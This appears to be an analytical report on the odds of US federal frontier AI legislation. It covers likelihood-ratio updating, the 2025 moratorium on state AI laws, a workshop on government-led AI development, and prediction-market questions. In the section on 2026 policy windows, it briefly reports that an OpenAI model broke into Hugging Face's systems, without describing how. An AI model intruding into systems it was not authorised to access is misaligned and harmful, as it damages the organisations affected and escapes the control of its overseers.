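Must-pass bills have become a more common route to enactment. The number of Senate bills that got past committee and then became law inside a larger package rose from 36 in 2017–2018 to 102 in 2021–2022. The hard part with the defense bill is getting a provision into the final text. Volden and Wiseman counted the bills whose language was included in a larger package, but not all the provisions that negotiators dropped, so their figures don't show how often an attempt succeeds.

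None of these three Congresses had one party holding both chambers and the other holding the presidency, as will be the case from January 2027. The Congress of 2007–2008 did, with Democrats controlling both chambers under President George W. Bush, and it passed 460 laws, one of the highest totals of the past two decades. This kind of divided government therefore doesn't stop Congress from passing laws in general, but many of those laws were minor, such as post office renamings, which a president has little reason to veto.

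These rates are for a single bill, but the forecast is usually about whether any frontier AI bill will pass. By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. If 40 bills each had an independent 3.5% chance, there would be a 76% chance that at least one would pass. That figure is far too high because the bills aren't independent. They compete for the same floor time, and the same president can veto them all.

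Past laws on technology are a closer comparison. Cruz and Klobuchar, who negotiated over frontier AI in 2026, had written the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent, the House passed it 409–2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. Congress can agree to act against a narrow harm that almost nobody defends. A frontier AI law would have organised opponents, as the 2022 privacy bill did, so its chances are lower.

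### Updating on a signal

A signal is an observable event that is more likely on some branches of a scenario tree than on others. Its likelihood ratio for an outcome is how many times more likely the signal is if that outcome will happen than if it won't.

Suppose an analyst gives a federal frontier AI law a 10% chance and imagines 1,000 possible futures. A law passes in 100 of them and fails in 900. Suppose also that a certain committee vote takes place in 60% of the futures with a law (60) and 20% of those without (180). The vote is three times as likely in futures with a law, so its likelihood ratio is 3. If the analyst sees the vote, the probability of a law rises to 60 out of 240, or 25%.

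If the deadline passes without a vote, 40 futures with a law and 720 without one remain, so the probability of a law falls to 5.3%. Analysts often forget to lower their estimate in this case because a committee's inaction doesn't make the news.

A signal that appears in 55% of futures with a law and 50% of those without has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. If 100 of 1,000 possible futures include a law, the signal appears in 55 of those and 450 of the others. Seeing it therefore raises the probability of a law from 10% to 55 out of 505, or 10.9%.

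The same calculation is quicker with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 3 produces odds of 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.

Analysts can multiply several ratios only if each signal adds new information. Two independent signals, each with a ratio of 2, would raise a 10% estimate to 31%. If the second signal is another news report about the same private talks as the first, the estimate should stay at 18%, its level after one signal.

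### Which signals deserve weight

A signal is strong if people would rarely send it unless they expected a law to pass. Sending one usually requires a sacrifice, such as giving up floor time, making a concession or angering an ally. The ratios below are rough judgments rather than measurements, and each assumes the analyst starts at 10%.

| Signal | Assumed likelihood ratio | New probability | Main reason |
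|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies spend more on campaigns | 1 | 10% | Donors may want a strong law, a weak one or none |
| A member introduces another AI bill | 1.05 | 10.4% | One member can do it alone |
| A poll finds the public worried about AI | 1.1 | 10.9% | Polls would probably find this either way |
| A committee holds a hearing | 1.2 | 11.8% | Nobody has to agree on a text |
| The president speaks in favour of a law | 1.3 | 12.6% | He can change his mind or reject the details |
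| An objection blocks a unanimous-consent request | 0.73 | 7.5% | One senator is enough |
| Committee members from both parties cosponsor one bill | 2 | 18% | They can influence whether it gets a vote |
| A Senate committee approves a bill with votes from both parties | 4 | 31% | Members have agreed on a text in public |
| The White House formally endorses a particular bill | 4 | 31% | It makes a veto much less likely |
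| Leaders schedule a bill for the Senate floor | 8 | 47% | Floor time is scarce |

These ratios should not all be multiplied together, since a bill that gets floor time has usually cleared a committee first. A White House endorsement would also make a committee vote more likely.

The committee ratio is lower than the ratio of about 12 implied by the historical rates, which rise from 3.5% at introduction to 31% after committee. Most introduced bills never had serious backing, and a committee vote separates them from the few that did. An analyst who gives a frontier AI law a 10% chance has already assumed that it has serious sponsors.

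The number of cosponsors is easy to overrate as a sign that a bill will pass. First Branch Forecast found that 22% of House bills with at least 218 sponsors became law, compared with 3.5% of all bills. But nearly a third of these popular bills concerned things such as commemorative coins and gold medals, and those advanced much more often than bills that changed policy. *Determinants of legislative success*, Thomas and Grofman's study of House committees in the early 1980s, found that a bill was more likely to get through if committee members from both parties cosponsored it. The total number of cosponsors made no significant difference once other factors were taken into account. For the FRONTIER Act, having sponsors on the committee handling it therefore matters more than going from six sponsors to sixty.

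Floor time is a strong signal because the Senate has so little of it. The Congressional Record shows that the Senate met for 664 hours in the first eight months of 2026 and still had 403 measures waiting on its calendar at the end of August. A majority leader who spends several days on an AI bill has to put off other business.

News about private talks is a much weaker signal. On September 14, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that the Senate Commerce Committee talks could advance that week, but by the end of the month they had stalled. Negotiators usually have reason to sound optimistic, so their admissions of failure are more informative. Cruz, who wanted the bill to move, told Everett and Gold that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement" and that any markup would have to wait until after the election.

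### Blocked requests in the Senate

In September 2026 John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that the request failed. Warner's request for his own AI bill also failed.

A rough calculation shows how weak this evidence is. Suppose each of the 100 senators has an independent 1% chance of objecting if a law is coming and a 2% chance if it isn't. At least one will object 63% of the time in the first case (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 87% of the time in the second (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Dividing the first probability by the second, before rounding, gives the ratio of 0.73 in the table.

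Who objects can matter more than the objection itself, because an objection made on behalf of the party leadership signals a much larger obstacle than one senator's personal complaint. The requests took little effort, so they are weak evidence that Kennedy or Warner expected to win. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that he did not know whether anyone would object. He also called passing an AI bill before the midterms "impossible", but he had a reason to be pessimistic about other bills, since he was presenting his own as the one that could pass quickly.

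### The White House, money, polls and elections

Trump's general remarks on AI have suggested different positions. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation, yet two weeks later he signed the accord and praised the companies for agreeing to safeguards. A formal statement that he would sign or veto a particular bill deserves more weight because it commits the administration to a position on specific legislative text.

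Republican leaders controlled both chambers between January and August 2026 and had little reason to send Trump bills he disliked, so the absence of vetoes in the Congressional Record for that period is less informative than it looks. Democratic leaders may send him such bills in 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward light regulation.

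Support from Republican congressional leaders would also be a strong sign. *Nonparty Government*, a study of majority parties' agendas from 1985 to 2016, found that when a majority party succeeded on its priorities, it usually had the endorsement of at least one top minority leader. It also usually had most of the minority's votes in at least one chamber. An AI bill that only Democrats praise would lack both.

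Campaign money is hard to interpret because companies, safety advocates and opponents of AI all spend it. *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) discusses Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a crowded primary while an industry-funded group campaigned against him. Any one candidate in a crowded field will probably lose, so a loss would be poor evidence that voters dislike AI regulation.

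Most Americans were already worried about AI in September 2026, so another poll with the same result would add little. Signs that voters were choosing candidates because of AI would be much stronger evidence, but Smith reports that AI was rarely the headline issue in the midterm campaigns.

An election changes who can block a bill, so an analyst should recalculate the affected branches of the forecast instead of applying one ratio to the final estimate. The 2026 results, for example, changed which bills can get a vote but left the president's veto in place.

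### Statistical models of bill survival

Researchers have trained computer models to predict whether bills will advance. Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012), in *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, collected all 51,762 bills introduced in the House from 1993 to 2011, of which 13.2% survived committee. Their model used logistic regression, which gives each feature of a bill a weight and converts the weighted total into a probability of survival.

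The basic features included the sponsor's party and state, whether the sponsor sat on or chaired the committee, and when the sponsor introduced the bill. Having a sponsor in the majority party helped a bill most. In the Congress of 2007–2008, for example, 18.0% of bills from the Democratic majority survived committee, compared with 8.5% of Republican bills. The researchers then added the words of the bill and estimates of how committee members would vote on it.

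The model was trained on bills from 1993 to 2008 and tested on the 6,571 bills of 2009–2010. Predicting that every bill would die gave an error rate of 12.6%. The basic features reduced it to 11.8%, and the full model reduced it to 9.6%.

A prediction of survival was quite informative, even though the improvement looks small. The model identified 314 of the 828 bills that survived (38%) and wrongly predicted survival for 120 of the 5,743 that died (2%). A prediction of survival therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 18. A prediction that a bill would die was much less informative, because the model missed most of the bills that survived.

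*Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2017) forecast whether bills would become law, using data on nearly 70,000 bills from 2001 to 2015, of which 2,513 were enacted. One model scored the language of each sentence, and another used facts such as whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party. Nay trained the models on earlier Congresses and tested them on the next one, and a combination of the two did best.

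Accuracy is misleading here because a model that always predicts failure is right about 96% of the time. Nay instead measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen successful bill above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The combined model scored 0.85 with the information available at introduction and 0.96 with the latest version of the bill. Because committees seldom rewrite bills they intend to ignore, part of that gain probably reflects how far the bill had already advanced.

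These models suggest modest adjustments for 2027. A frontier AI bill has better odds if its sponsor is a Democrat on the relevant committee, and better still if it is introduced early in the Congress. But the models can't account for a private disagreement between Cruz and Klobuchar, or for whether Trump would accept safeguards in exchange for an override of state laws. They also count a bill as a failure if its text becomes law inside another bill, which happens more often now than in the years the models cover. Their data also contain few close precedents for a contested law on a new technology.

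### Policy windows and the incidents of 2026

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in 1984 why Congress can ignore an issue for years and then act quickly. He described three streams that develop separately: problems that people notice, policies that specialists have prepared, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when the three come together, often with the help of someone who has been waiting to promote a particular solution, and it may close within months.

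Thomas Birkland studied what he called focusing events, which are one cause of such windows. They are sudden and fairly rare, they cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and the public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time. He compared oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents, and found that their effects depended partly on whether organised groups were ready to use them. Congress passed an oil pollution law within 17 months of the Exxon Valdez spill in March 1989, although similar bills had failed for more than a decade.

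The AI incidents of 2026 put regulation on the political agenda. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and by September technology executives were themselves asking for regulation, PBS News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but saw no quick path to a law. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress passed safeguards.

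Specialists had prepared many policies, but lawmakers disagreed about them. Senator John Kennedy wanted companies to control an emergency switch, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, noted that no vote was scheduled on either proposal or on Hawley's safety bill.

Politics was an even greater obstacle to legislation, with an election weeks away and a president who preferred voluntary measures. On the day of the accord, Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). By early December Congress had enacted no frontier AI law.

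Kingdon's theory fits these events, but an analyst could easily have made it fit a different result. If Congress had passed a law, the analyst could have said that the streams had come together. To forecast with the theory, the analyst has to specify in advance what would count as an open window. For 2027, the test might be a bill backed by both a Democratic committee chair and the White House while AI safety is among the leading national news stories.

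Birkland's work suggests that incidents attract attention more reliably than they produce laws. An analyst can also learn from the lack of a law. Suppose that before July the analyst saw a 30% chance that Congress was highly responsive to incidents of this size and a 70% chance that it was unresponsive. A highly responsive Congress would have a 50% chance of legislating within five months, and an unresponsive one would have a 5% chance. After five months without a law, the probability that Congress is highly responsive falls to (0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95), or 18%.

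### The attempt to ban state AI laws in 2025

The failed moratorium on state AI laws is a good case for practising these updates because its prospects changed several times in six weeks. On May 22, 2025, the House voted 215–214 to pass a budget reconciliation bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

House passage was weaker evidence of support for the ban on state AI laws than it seemed, because members were voting on a huge package of taxes and spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known the ban was in it. In June, IAPP's *Congressional pushback on proposed US state-level AI law moratorium increases* described the growing opposition. Democrat Frank Pallone called the provision a "giant gift to Big Tech".

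The ban also had to satisfy the Byrd Rule, the Senate's limit on policy provisions in reconciliation bills. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether a provision complies. *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule* (Weil, 2025), published by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), argued that the ban did not. In 2021 the parliamentarian had advised that a minimum wage increase and a plan to give immigrants legal status broke the rule, though both had a much clearer effect on the budget than the ban. Weil also thought the ban almost certainly lacked the votes to pass as an ordinary bill.

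A careful analyst might have given the ban a 25% chance of clearing the Byrd Rule and, if it did, a 40% chance of surviving the votes that followed, for an overall chance of 10%.

Senate Republicans then rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explains that tying it to spending made a favourable ruling more likely. On June 21 the parliamentarian cleared the revised ban, so a simple majority could pass it, as Hendrix (2025) reported in *Proposed Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws Clears Hurdle in US Senate*.

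The favourable ruling should have raised the analyst's estimate that the ban will become law from 10% to 40%. Out of 100 possible futures, the ban becomes law in 10, all of which include a favourable ruling. Only 15 of the other 90 include one. The ban therefore becomes law in 10 of the 25 futures with a favourable ruling, and the ruling has a likelihood ratio of 6.

Weil was probably right about the House text, but his list of ways forward for Republicans did not include rewriting the ban as a grant condition, so an analyst who relied on it would have missed that scenario. Treating the ruling as a victory would have been the opposite mistake, because four of the 53 Republican senators could join the Democrats to remove the ban, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had already raised concerns. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine that feared a patchwork of state rules, warned on June 24 that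 the Senate might still drop the ban.

The ban's prospects worsened in the last week of June. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), also from LawAI, pointed out that the text seemed to put all $42.45 billion of the broadband programme at risk, although the bill added only $500 million. The text also seemed to let private companies sue to enforce the ban. Senators could have fixed both problems with amendments. The concessions made by the ban's supporters were a worse sign. They cut its length to five years and added exceptions, and Blackburn agreed to a compromise and then abandoned it. Sponsors who already have the votes rarely make such concessions, so an estimate of about 20% for the ban's passage would have been reasonable.

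On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, ending its chance of passing in that bill. But the margin exaggerates how many senators opposed overriding state laws, because even Cruz, the ban's leading supporter, voted to remove it once he knew it would lose. The vote was therefore a poor guide to whether Republicans would try again, and they soon did.

In an essay collected under *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, LawAI judged the November 20 attempt to add an override of state AI laws to the defense bill unlikely to succeed. It argued that a new moratorium would need to be paired with substantive federal AI policy to have a realistic chance, and that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to get past a filibuster. The defense bill was very likely to pass, but the override would have made passage harder. An estimate of 5–10% for the override's chances would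 have fit the evidence, and Congress left it out of the bill.

| Date in 2025 | New evidence | Reasonable chance that the ban becomes law in that bill |
|---|---|---|
| May 22 | The House passes the ban inside a budget bill | 10% |
| June 21 | The parliamentarian clears a rewritten version | 40% |
| June 30 | Sponsors make concessions and a compromise collapses | 20% |
| July 1 | The Senate votes 99–1 to remove it | 0% |
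| November 20 | Republicans try to add an override to the defense bill | 5–10% |

The percentages are illustrative, and sensible ones are easier to choose once the result is known. But observers could see at the time which direction each change should go, and that clearing a procedural hurdle did not mean having the votes.

### The 2026 elections and the phases of AI politics

In early 2026, Leicht predicted deadlock until the midterms, because Democrats could get better terms by waiting. He expected a brief window for a deal to open when the new Congress met and to close as the presidential primaries began, probably in late 2027, because candidates would rather campaign on AI than settle the issue.

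The first prediction was largely correct. Congress passed no frontier AI law before the midterms, and Democrats gained by waiting. Leicht also expected little policy beyond lawsuits over Trump's order against state laws, but the White House created a voluntary testing programme and negotiated the accord. He also did not foresee that Senate Republicans would discuss letting the government block models.

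Leicht was right that the elections would reveal little about what voters want from AI policy. However, he expected the window to close partly because majorities are thin, so a few members with electoral motives could defeat a compromise. Democrats will instead have a large majority in the House, although they will still need Republican votes in the Senate.

The second phase begins in January 2027. Leicht thinks Trump would probably sign a bill that passed Congress, because vetoing a rare consensus on AI would hurt Vice President JD Vance's presidential campaign. Londono's argument depends on Trump being willing to veto a bill he considers too strict. Both could be right if Democrats choose a fairly light bill. If they send Trump a strict one with substantial Republican support, his decision will show which view of him is more accurate.

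Leicht's account also contains a tension. He expects growing public attention to make lawmakers want a law in early 2027 but a fight by the end of that year. Some will want the fight from the start, particularly senators who plan to run for president. An election season also doesn't always stop Congress from passing laws. In April 2024, during the presidential campaign, it passed a law forcing the sale or ban of TikTok by attaching it to a foreign aid package.

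If Leicht is right about the timing, earlier signals should count for more. A Senate committee vote in April 2027 would leave about six months before the primaries begin to dominate politics, while the same vote in January 2028 would leave almost none. An analyst who accepts his account should also lower the estimate a little for each month of 2027 in which no committee acts.

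## Published probabilities and what they measure

Published probabilities for US AI regulation range from 1% to more than 70%, largely because forecasters were answering different questions. Experts have studied government-led development most thoroughly, while traders have mostly bet on whether Congress will pass a law.

### A workshop on government-led development

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, held a three-hour online workshop on whether the US government would lead the project that builds the first very powerful AI system. Anderson-Samways and Delaney note in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* that earlier predictions on the subject had not used structured forecasting methods.

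AIR-10 is the name for an AI system that would make leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and designing new kinds of model. In principle, researchers could test for it by randomly assigning teams to work either for ten weeks without any AI newer than 2022 or for one week with the new system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which team had produced which. If nobody ran the test, a panel of experts would decide whether a system qualified.

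Under the workshop's rules, a project counted as government-led only if the federal government both decided whether and when to start or stop developing the model and acquired the finished model. If the White House received daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but let it finish, the project would count as private, although the government would have blocking power on the ladder described earlier. A law requiring companies to hand over a copy of any militarily important model would not make a project government-led either, because the government would acquire the model without deciding whether and when to start or stop developing it.

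Participants had to assume that someone in the United States would build AIR-10 by the end of 2035, then estimate the chance that the project would be government-led. They did not have to estimate whether or when AIR-10 would arrive.

The organisers drew up a list of 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy. The experts' past employers included the Defense Department, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and two major AI companies.

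The workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method that does not require the group to agree. The Delphi method collects expert estimates over several rounds. Each participant first made a private forecast and gave reasons. The organisers then revealed everyone's answers under pseudonyms and presented historical data. After a discussion led by a facilitator, participants made their final forecasts, and the organisers averaged them.

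The historical data covered 35 American innovations in five reference classes, meaning groups of past cases that resemble AIR-10 in some way.

| Reference class | Share that were government-led |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
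| Past AI developments | 23% |

The organisers' statistical tool gave a 59% chance of a government-led AIR-10 (90% interval 21–88%) when every class had equal weight. But the result depends heavily on which cases are included. The organisers left out technologies that several countries had developed, including railways, electricity and the automobile. Private inventors and companies did most of the work on these, so leaving them out probably raised the government's share of general-purpose technologies.

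### What the participants predicted

The average forecast was 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the experts 40%, but the groups were so small that one expert moving from 40% to 80% would have raised the experts' average by eight points.

Participants also gave a 90% interval, which averaged 11–61%. The organisers told them to imagine an ideal forecaster with all the available information and give the range in which that person's answer would probably fall. The width therefore shows how far participants thought better information could move their estimates.

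They also divided the overall probability among five forms of government-led project.

| Form | What would happen | Average forecast | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% | It would not have to pick one winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| Private contractor | One company agrees to build the system under contract | 9% | The company would gain funding and perhaps legal protection | The government would have to pick a winner |
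| Government laboratory | One government laboratory does all the work | 4% | The government could ban private work and hire the staff | Government laboratories are far behind in talent and computing power |
| Nationalisation | A company starts the project and a government laboratory finishes it | 4% | A disaster could call for fast action | Employees might resign in protest |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to build the system | 3% | A military rival might make a sudden advance | Companies already want to build it |

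The consortium's lead is partly due to its broad definition, which covered any project with two or more laboratories. Most participants' forecasts were consistent. For seven of the 11, the five probabilities added up exactly to the overall forecast. Three were off by one percentage point and one by eight.

Those who argued for a higher probability mainly cited competition with China. Four participants thought the government would prefer to support private companies, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive before slow-moving officials had a project ready. Three thought officials were more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it.

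If the government led the project, participants saw a 46% chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would control it. Multiplying this by the 34% chance of a government-led project gives about a 16% chance of a project under military or intelligence control. Several participants' early answers to this question were unusable because they had overlooked the condition that a government-led project had succeeded.

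Participants' forecasts changed little after discussion. Their first forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final ones (R² = 0.9). R² would be 1 even if everyone had added ten points, so it doesn't by itself show that forecasts stayed the same. Eight of the 11 participants raised their overall forecasts after seeing the historical data, but Anderson-Samways and Delaney report that the changes were fairly small on average. The intervals didn't narrow either. Their average width went from 48.9 to 50.1 points, and three hours of discussion had evidently not uncovered a fact that could settle the disagreement.

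It is also unclear how far to trust the Delphi method, because Anderson-Samways and Delaney found only two studies suggesting that it works over decades. A study of superforecasters' long-range forecasts covered things that change slowly, but a government takeover of AI development would not be a slow change. Anderson-Samways and Delaney therefore suggest that the real uncertainty could be wider than 11–61%.

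### Government-led development since the workshop

The workshop's 34% assumes that AIR-10 arrives and allows until 2035, so it is not the probability of government-led development by January 2029. If an analyst sees a 40% chance that an American project builds AIR-10 by January 2029, and a 20% chance that such an early project would be government-led, the chance of a government-led AIR-10 by then is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. The chance of the government-led class could be higher, since officials could be directing the country's main AI effort before it reached AIR-10.

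The 34% also depends on when AIR-10 is expected to arrive. Suppose a project would have a 20% chance of being government-led if AIR-10 arrived early and a 48% chance if it arrived late. With even odds of early and late arrival, the overall chance is 34%. If the chance of early arrival rises to 80%, the overall chance falls to about 26%, even with no change in government policy.

Federal officials have put much more pressure on AI companies since the workshop, most visibly when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, followed an instrument that tracks Anthropic's expected value, which fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion after the designation and recovered within a day or two. Traders apparently did not expect the government to cripple the company. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production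 Act against Anthropic, but the threat concerned a model that already existed, so the result would not have counted as a government-led project under the workshop's rules.

The government has also sought part-ownership of technology companies. In June 2026, FutureSearch (2026), which publishes forecasts on market questions, described active negotiations over a federal stake in OpenAI. It put the chance of a federal stake in Anthropic by January 2027 at 20%. The workshop's definition of a government laboratory requires majority ownership or a majority of the managers or directors, so a minority stake alone would not make OpenAI one.

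The administration announced its own AI programme, the Genesis Mission, in November 2025. In its *AI Policy 2026 Preview*, Capstone, a firm that advises investors on policy, compares the programme to the Manhattan Project and expects that, if funded, it will make the government a leading user of AI cloud computing. But the programme's purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI, which doesn't require the government to build the most capable general-purpose model.

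Two participants doubted that the administration would want to coordinate a large collaboration with industry. The White House accord weakens their argument, although bringing six rivals together on safety audits is much easier than merging their research. These events make government control look more plausible than it did in early 2025, but none meets either half of the workshop's definition.

Crowd forecasts on related questions vary widely. At the time of the workshop, Metaculus users gave a 13% chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI". Metaculus' question *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), which has a deadline at the end of 2028, stood at 20% in October 2025. A similar market question with a 2030 deadline was at 40% in June 2026, according to Octagon AI. Taking control of any AI company is a much easier condition to meet than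 leading the first AIR-10 project, because taking control of a small company would count.

### Crowd and market questions on federal rules

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 27 cents implies a probability of roughly 27%. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, and Manifold uses play money. Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative combine people's forecasts without trading.

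The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the federal government would enact legislation in 2025 that "substantively" regulated AI or authorised such regulation. To count, the law had to create binding requirements specific to AI, such as safety standards or prohibited uses. The crowd's final forecast was 1%, and no such law passed. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law that year, but RAND explained in its background text that the act dealt with publishing content and did not directly regulate AI systems.

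Several questions for 2026 sound alike. BetaPoly's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* (2025) displays Polymarket's data and reproduces its rules, and ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* does the same for Kalshi. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* gives an earlier Kalshi price. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* drew by far the most forecasters. Manifold's question of the same title settles according to the Metaculus result, while its *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* is only about overriding state laws.

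| Question | Date and probability | Deadline | What counts as yes | Trading or participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | December 2025: 1% | December 31, 2025 | A statute with binding requirements specific to AI | No trading |
| Polymarket | May 2026: 27% | December 31, 2026 | A statute that bans certain AI systems, limits their training or use, or requires human oversight | About $98,000 |
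| Kalshi | March 2026: 32%; June 3, 2026: 17% | January 1, 2027 | A statute that limits the creation, training, use or foreign trade of language-model products | About $7,100 |
| Metaculus | Late July 2026: 21% | December 31, 2026 | A statute or executive order with a safety requirement based on a model's general capability | 820 forecasters |
| Manifold, copy of Metaculus | May 2026: 26% | December 31, 2026 | Same as Metaculus | About 6,900 in play money |
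| Manifold, preemption | March 2026: 24% | January 3, 2027 | A statute that expressly overrides state AI rules or penalises states for them | About 2,300 in play money |

All of these prices predate the Senate talks, the White House accord and the midterm elections, so they are poor guides to the odds in December 2026. On September 16, Everett and Gold wrote that the chance for Congress to act before the midterms had essentially passed. With less than a month left in the year and no frontier AI bill close to passing, the probability of a statute in 2026 should be a few percent at most.

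### The same beliefs can give very different numbers

Suppose an analyst considers five possible federal actions in a year and treats them as independent. The table gives an invented probability for each action and shows whether that action would settle each question as yes. For comparison, the table also applies RAND's 2025 criteria to the same year.

| Federal action | Probability | RAND | Polymarket | Kalshi | Metaculus | Manifold preemption |
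|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law makes frontier developers report safety incidents | 3% | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | No |
| An executive order requires safety tests before release | 10% | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| A law bars AI companions for children | 8% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A law bans sales of AI software to one country | 4% | Unclear | Probably not | Yes | Unclear | No |
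| A law overrides state AI rules and does nothing else | 2% | Probably not | No | No | No | Yes |
| Chance of at least one action that counts | | 11% | 8% | 12% | 13% | 2% |

The totals count "unclear" and "probably not" as no. For Metaculus, for example, the chance that neither qualifying action happens is 0.97 × 0.90, or 87%, so the total is 13%. An analyst with a single set of beliefs would therefore give five answers ranging from 2% to 13%, none of which is the probability of "AI regulation".

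Some real events also fall outside these definitions. The June ban on foreign users of Claude Fable 5 did not qualify under Kalshi's rules, which cover restrictions on selling American language models abroad only if a bill becomes law. The order that created voluntary federal reviews did not settle the Metaculus question because it imposed no requirement.

The FRONTIER Act might become law without clearly settling Polymarket's market on an "AI safety bill". Its disclosure and audit rules are not on Polymarket's list, and traders could disagree about whether the commerce secretary's power to suspend a model counts as forbidding "specific AI systems".

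Disputes over whether an event has occurred also arise in heavily traded markets. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes a market on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform by the end of the year. The company opened the platform to a small group of testers. Traders disagreed about whether that counted as going "live", and the question went to a vote.

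### Misread deadlines

Polymarket's deadline is December 31, 2026, but some press reports treated a "before 2027" market as if it ran to the end of 2027.

The error makes a large difference. If the chance of a law were the same every month, a 27% chance over the last seven months of 2026 would correspond to about 57% over the nineteen months to the end of 2027. A reader who thought the 27% covered all nineteen months would infer only an 11% chance for those seven months. But the monthly chance would not stay constant, since a new Congress meets in January 2027, so this calculation is not a sound way to convert the old price into a forecast for 2027.

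The published question closest to the January 2029 horizon, on Metaculus, is whether a federal law, regulation or executive order will mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029. The probability was 35% in August 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). Another Metaculus page shows that it had dropped to 25% by October, with 114 forecasters. Because an executive order would count, the probability is too broad for a forecast about Congress. Both figures also predate the AI incidents of 2026 and the Democratic victory.

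The October page gave a 72% chance that, before 2028, a new US law would regulate powerful open-source AI more tightly than closed-source AI. Judging by the question titles alone, this is hard to reconcile with a 25% chance of mandatory safety checks by a later date, although a law could restrict publication of a model without requiring any checks. An analyst should read the full criteria before using either number.

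### Thin trading

Differences in wording do not explain every gap between the markets. Kalshi's rules cover nearly everything on Polymarket's list except requirements for human oversight, and they also cover some trade restrictions. The Kalshi price should therefore usually be at least about as high as Polymarket's. But Kalshi was at 17% in early June, a few weeks after Polymarket was at 27%. At least one price was wrong, unless traders gave a law on human oversight about a 10% chance or important news arrived in between.

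A well-informed trader could profit from such an error, but not by much. Suppose the price is 27 cents and the trader believes the real chance is 5%. A contract that pays $1 if no law passes costs 73 cents and is worth 95 cents to the trader, for an expected profit of 22 cents. If only 500 contracts are available near that price, the total expected profit is about $110, which is too little to justify a careful study of Congress.

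The markets on AI law are so small that one trader might move the price. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, which tracks Polymarket, showed no trades in the 24 hours to May 18, 2026, and only $1,900 available for trading. In another snapshot, Orrery's *The market moved* showed a price of 23 cents, down seven points in a day, and a trading volume of $151.51. The page suggested that traders might be reacting to new information, but one person selling a few hundred contracts could have had the same effect. Kalshi's market had $31 of trades in a day.

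Total volume can also be misleading. Polymarket's version of the question for 2025 attracted 499 traders and $110,000, according to Struct. One late trade was a $918 bet that no law would pass, at 99.9 cents a contract. It could earn less than a dollar, so it added to the volume but provided little information about what Congress would do.

Very low probabilities tend to stay too high for a similar reason. If a contract trades at 3 cents and the event is almost impossible, betting against it earns about 3% when the market closes. A trader who would have to wait seven months could do nearly as well with a savings account.

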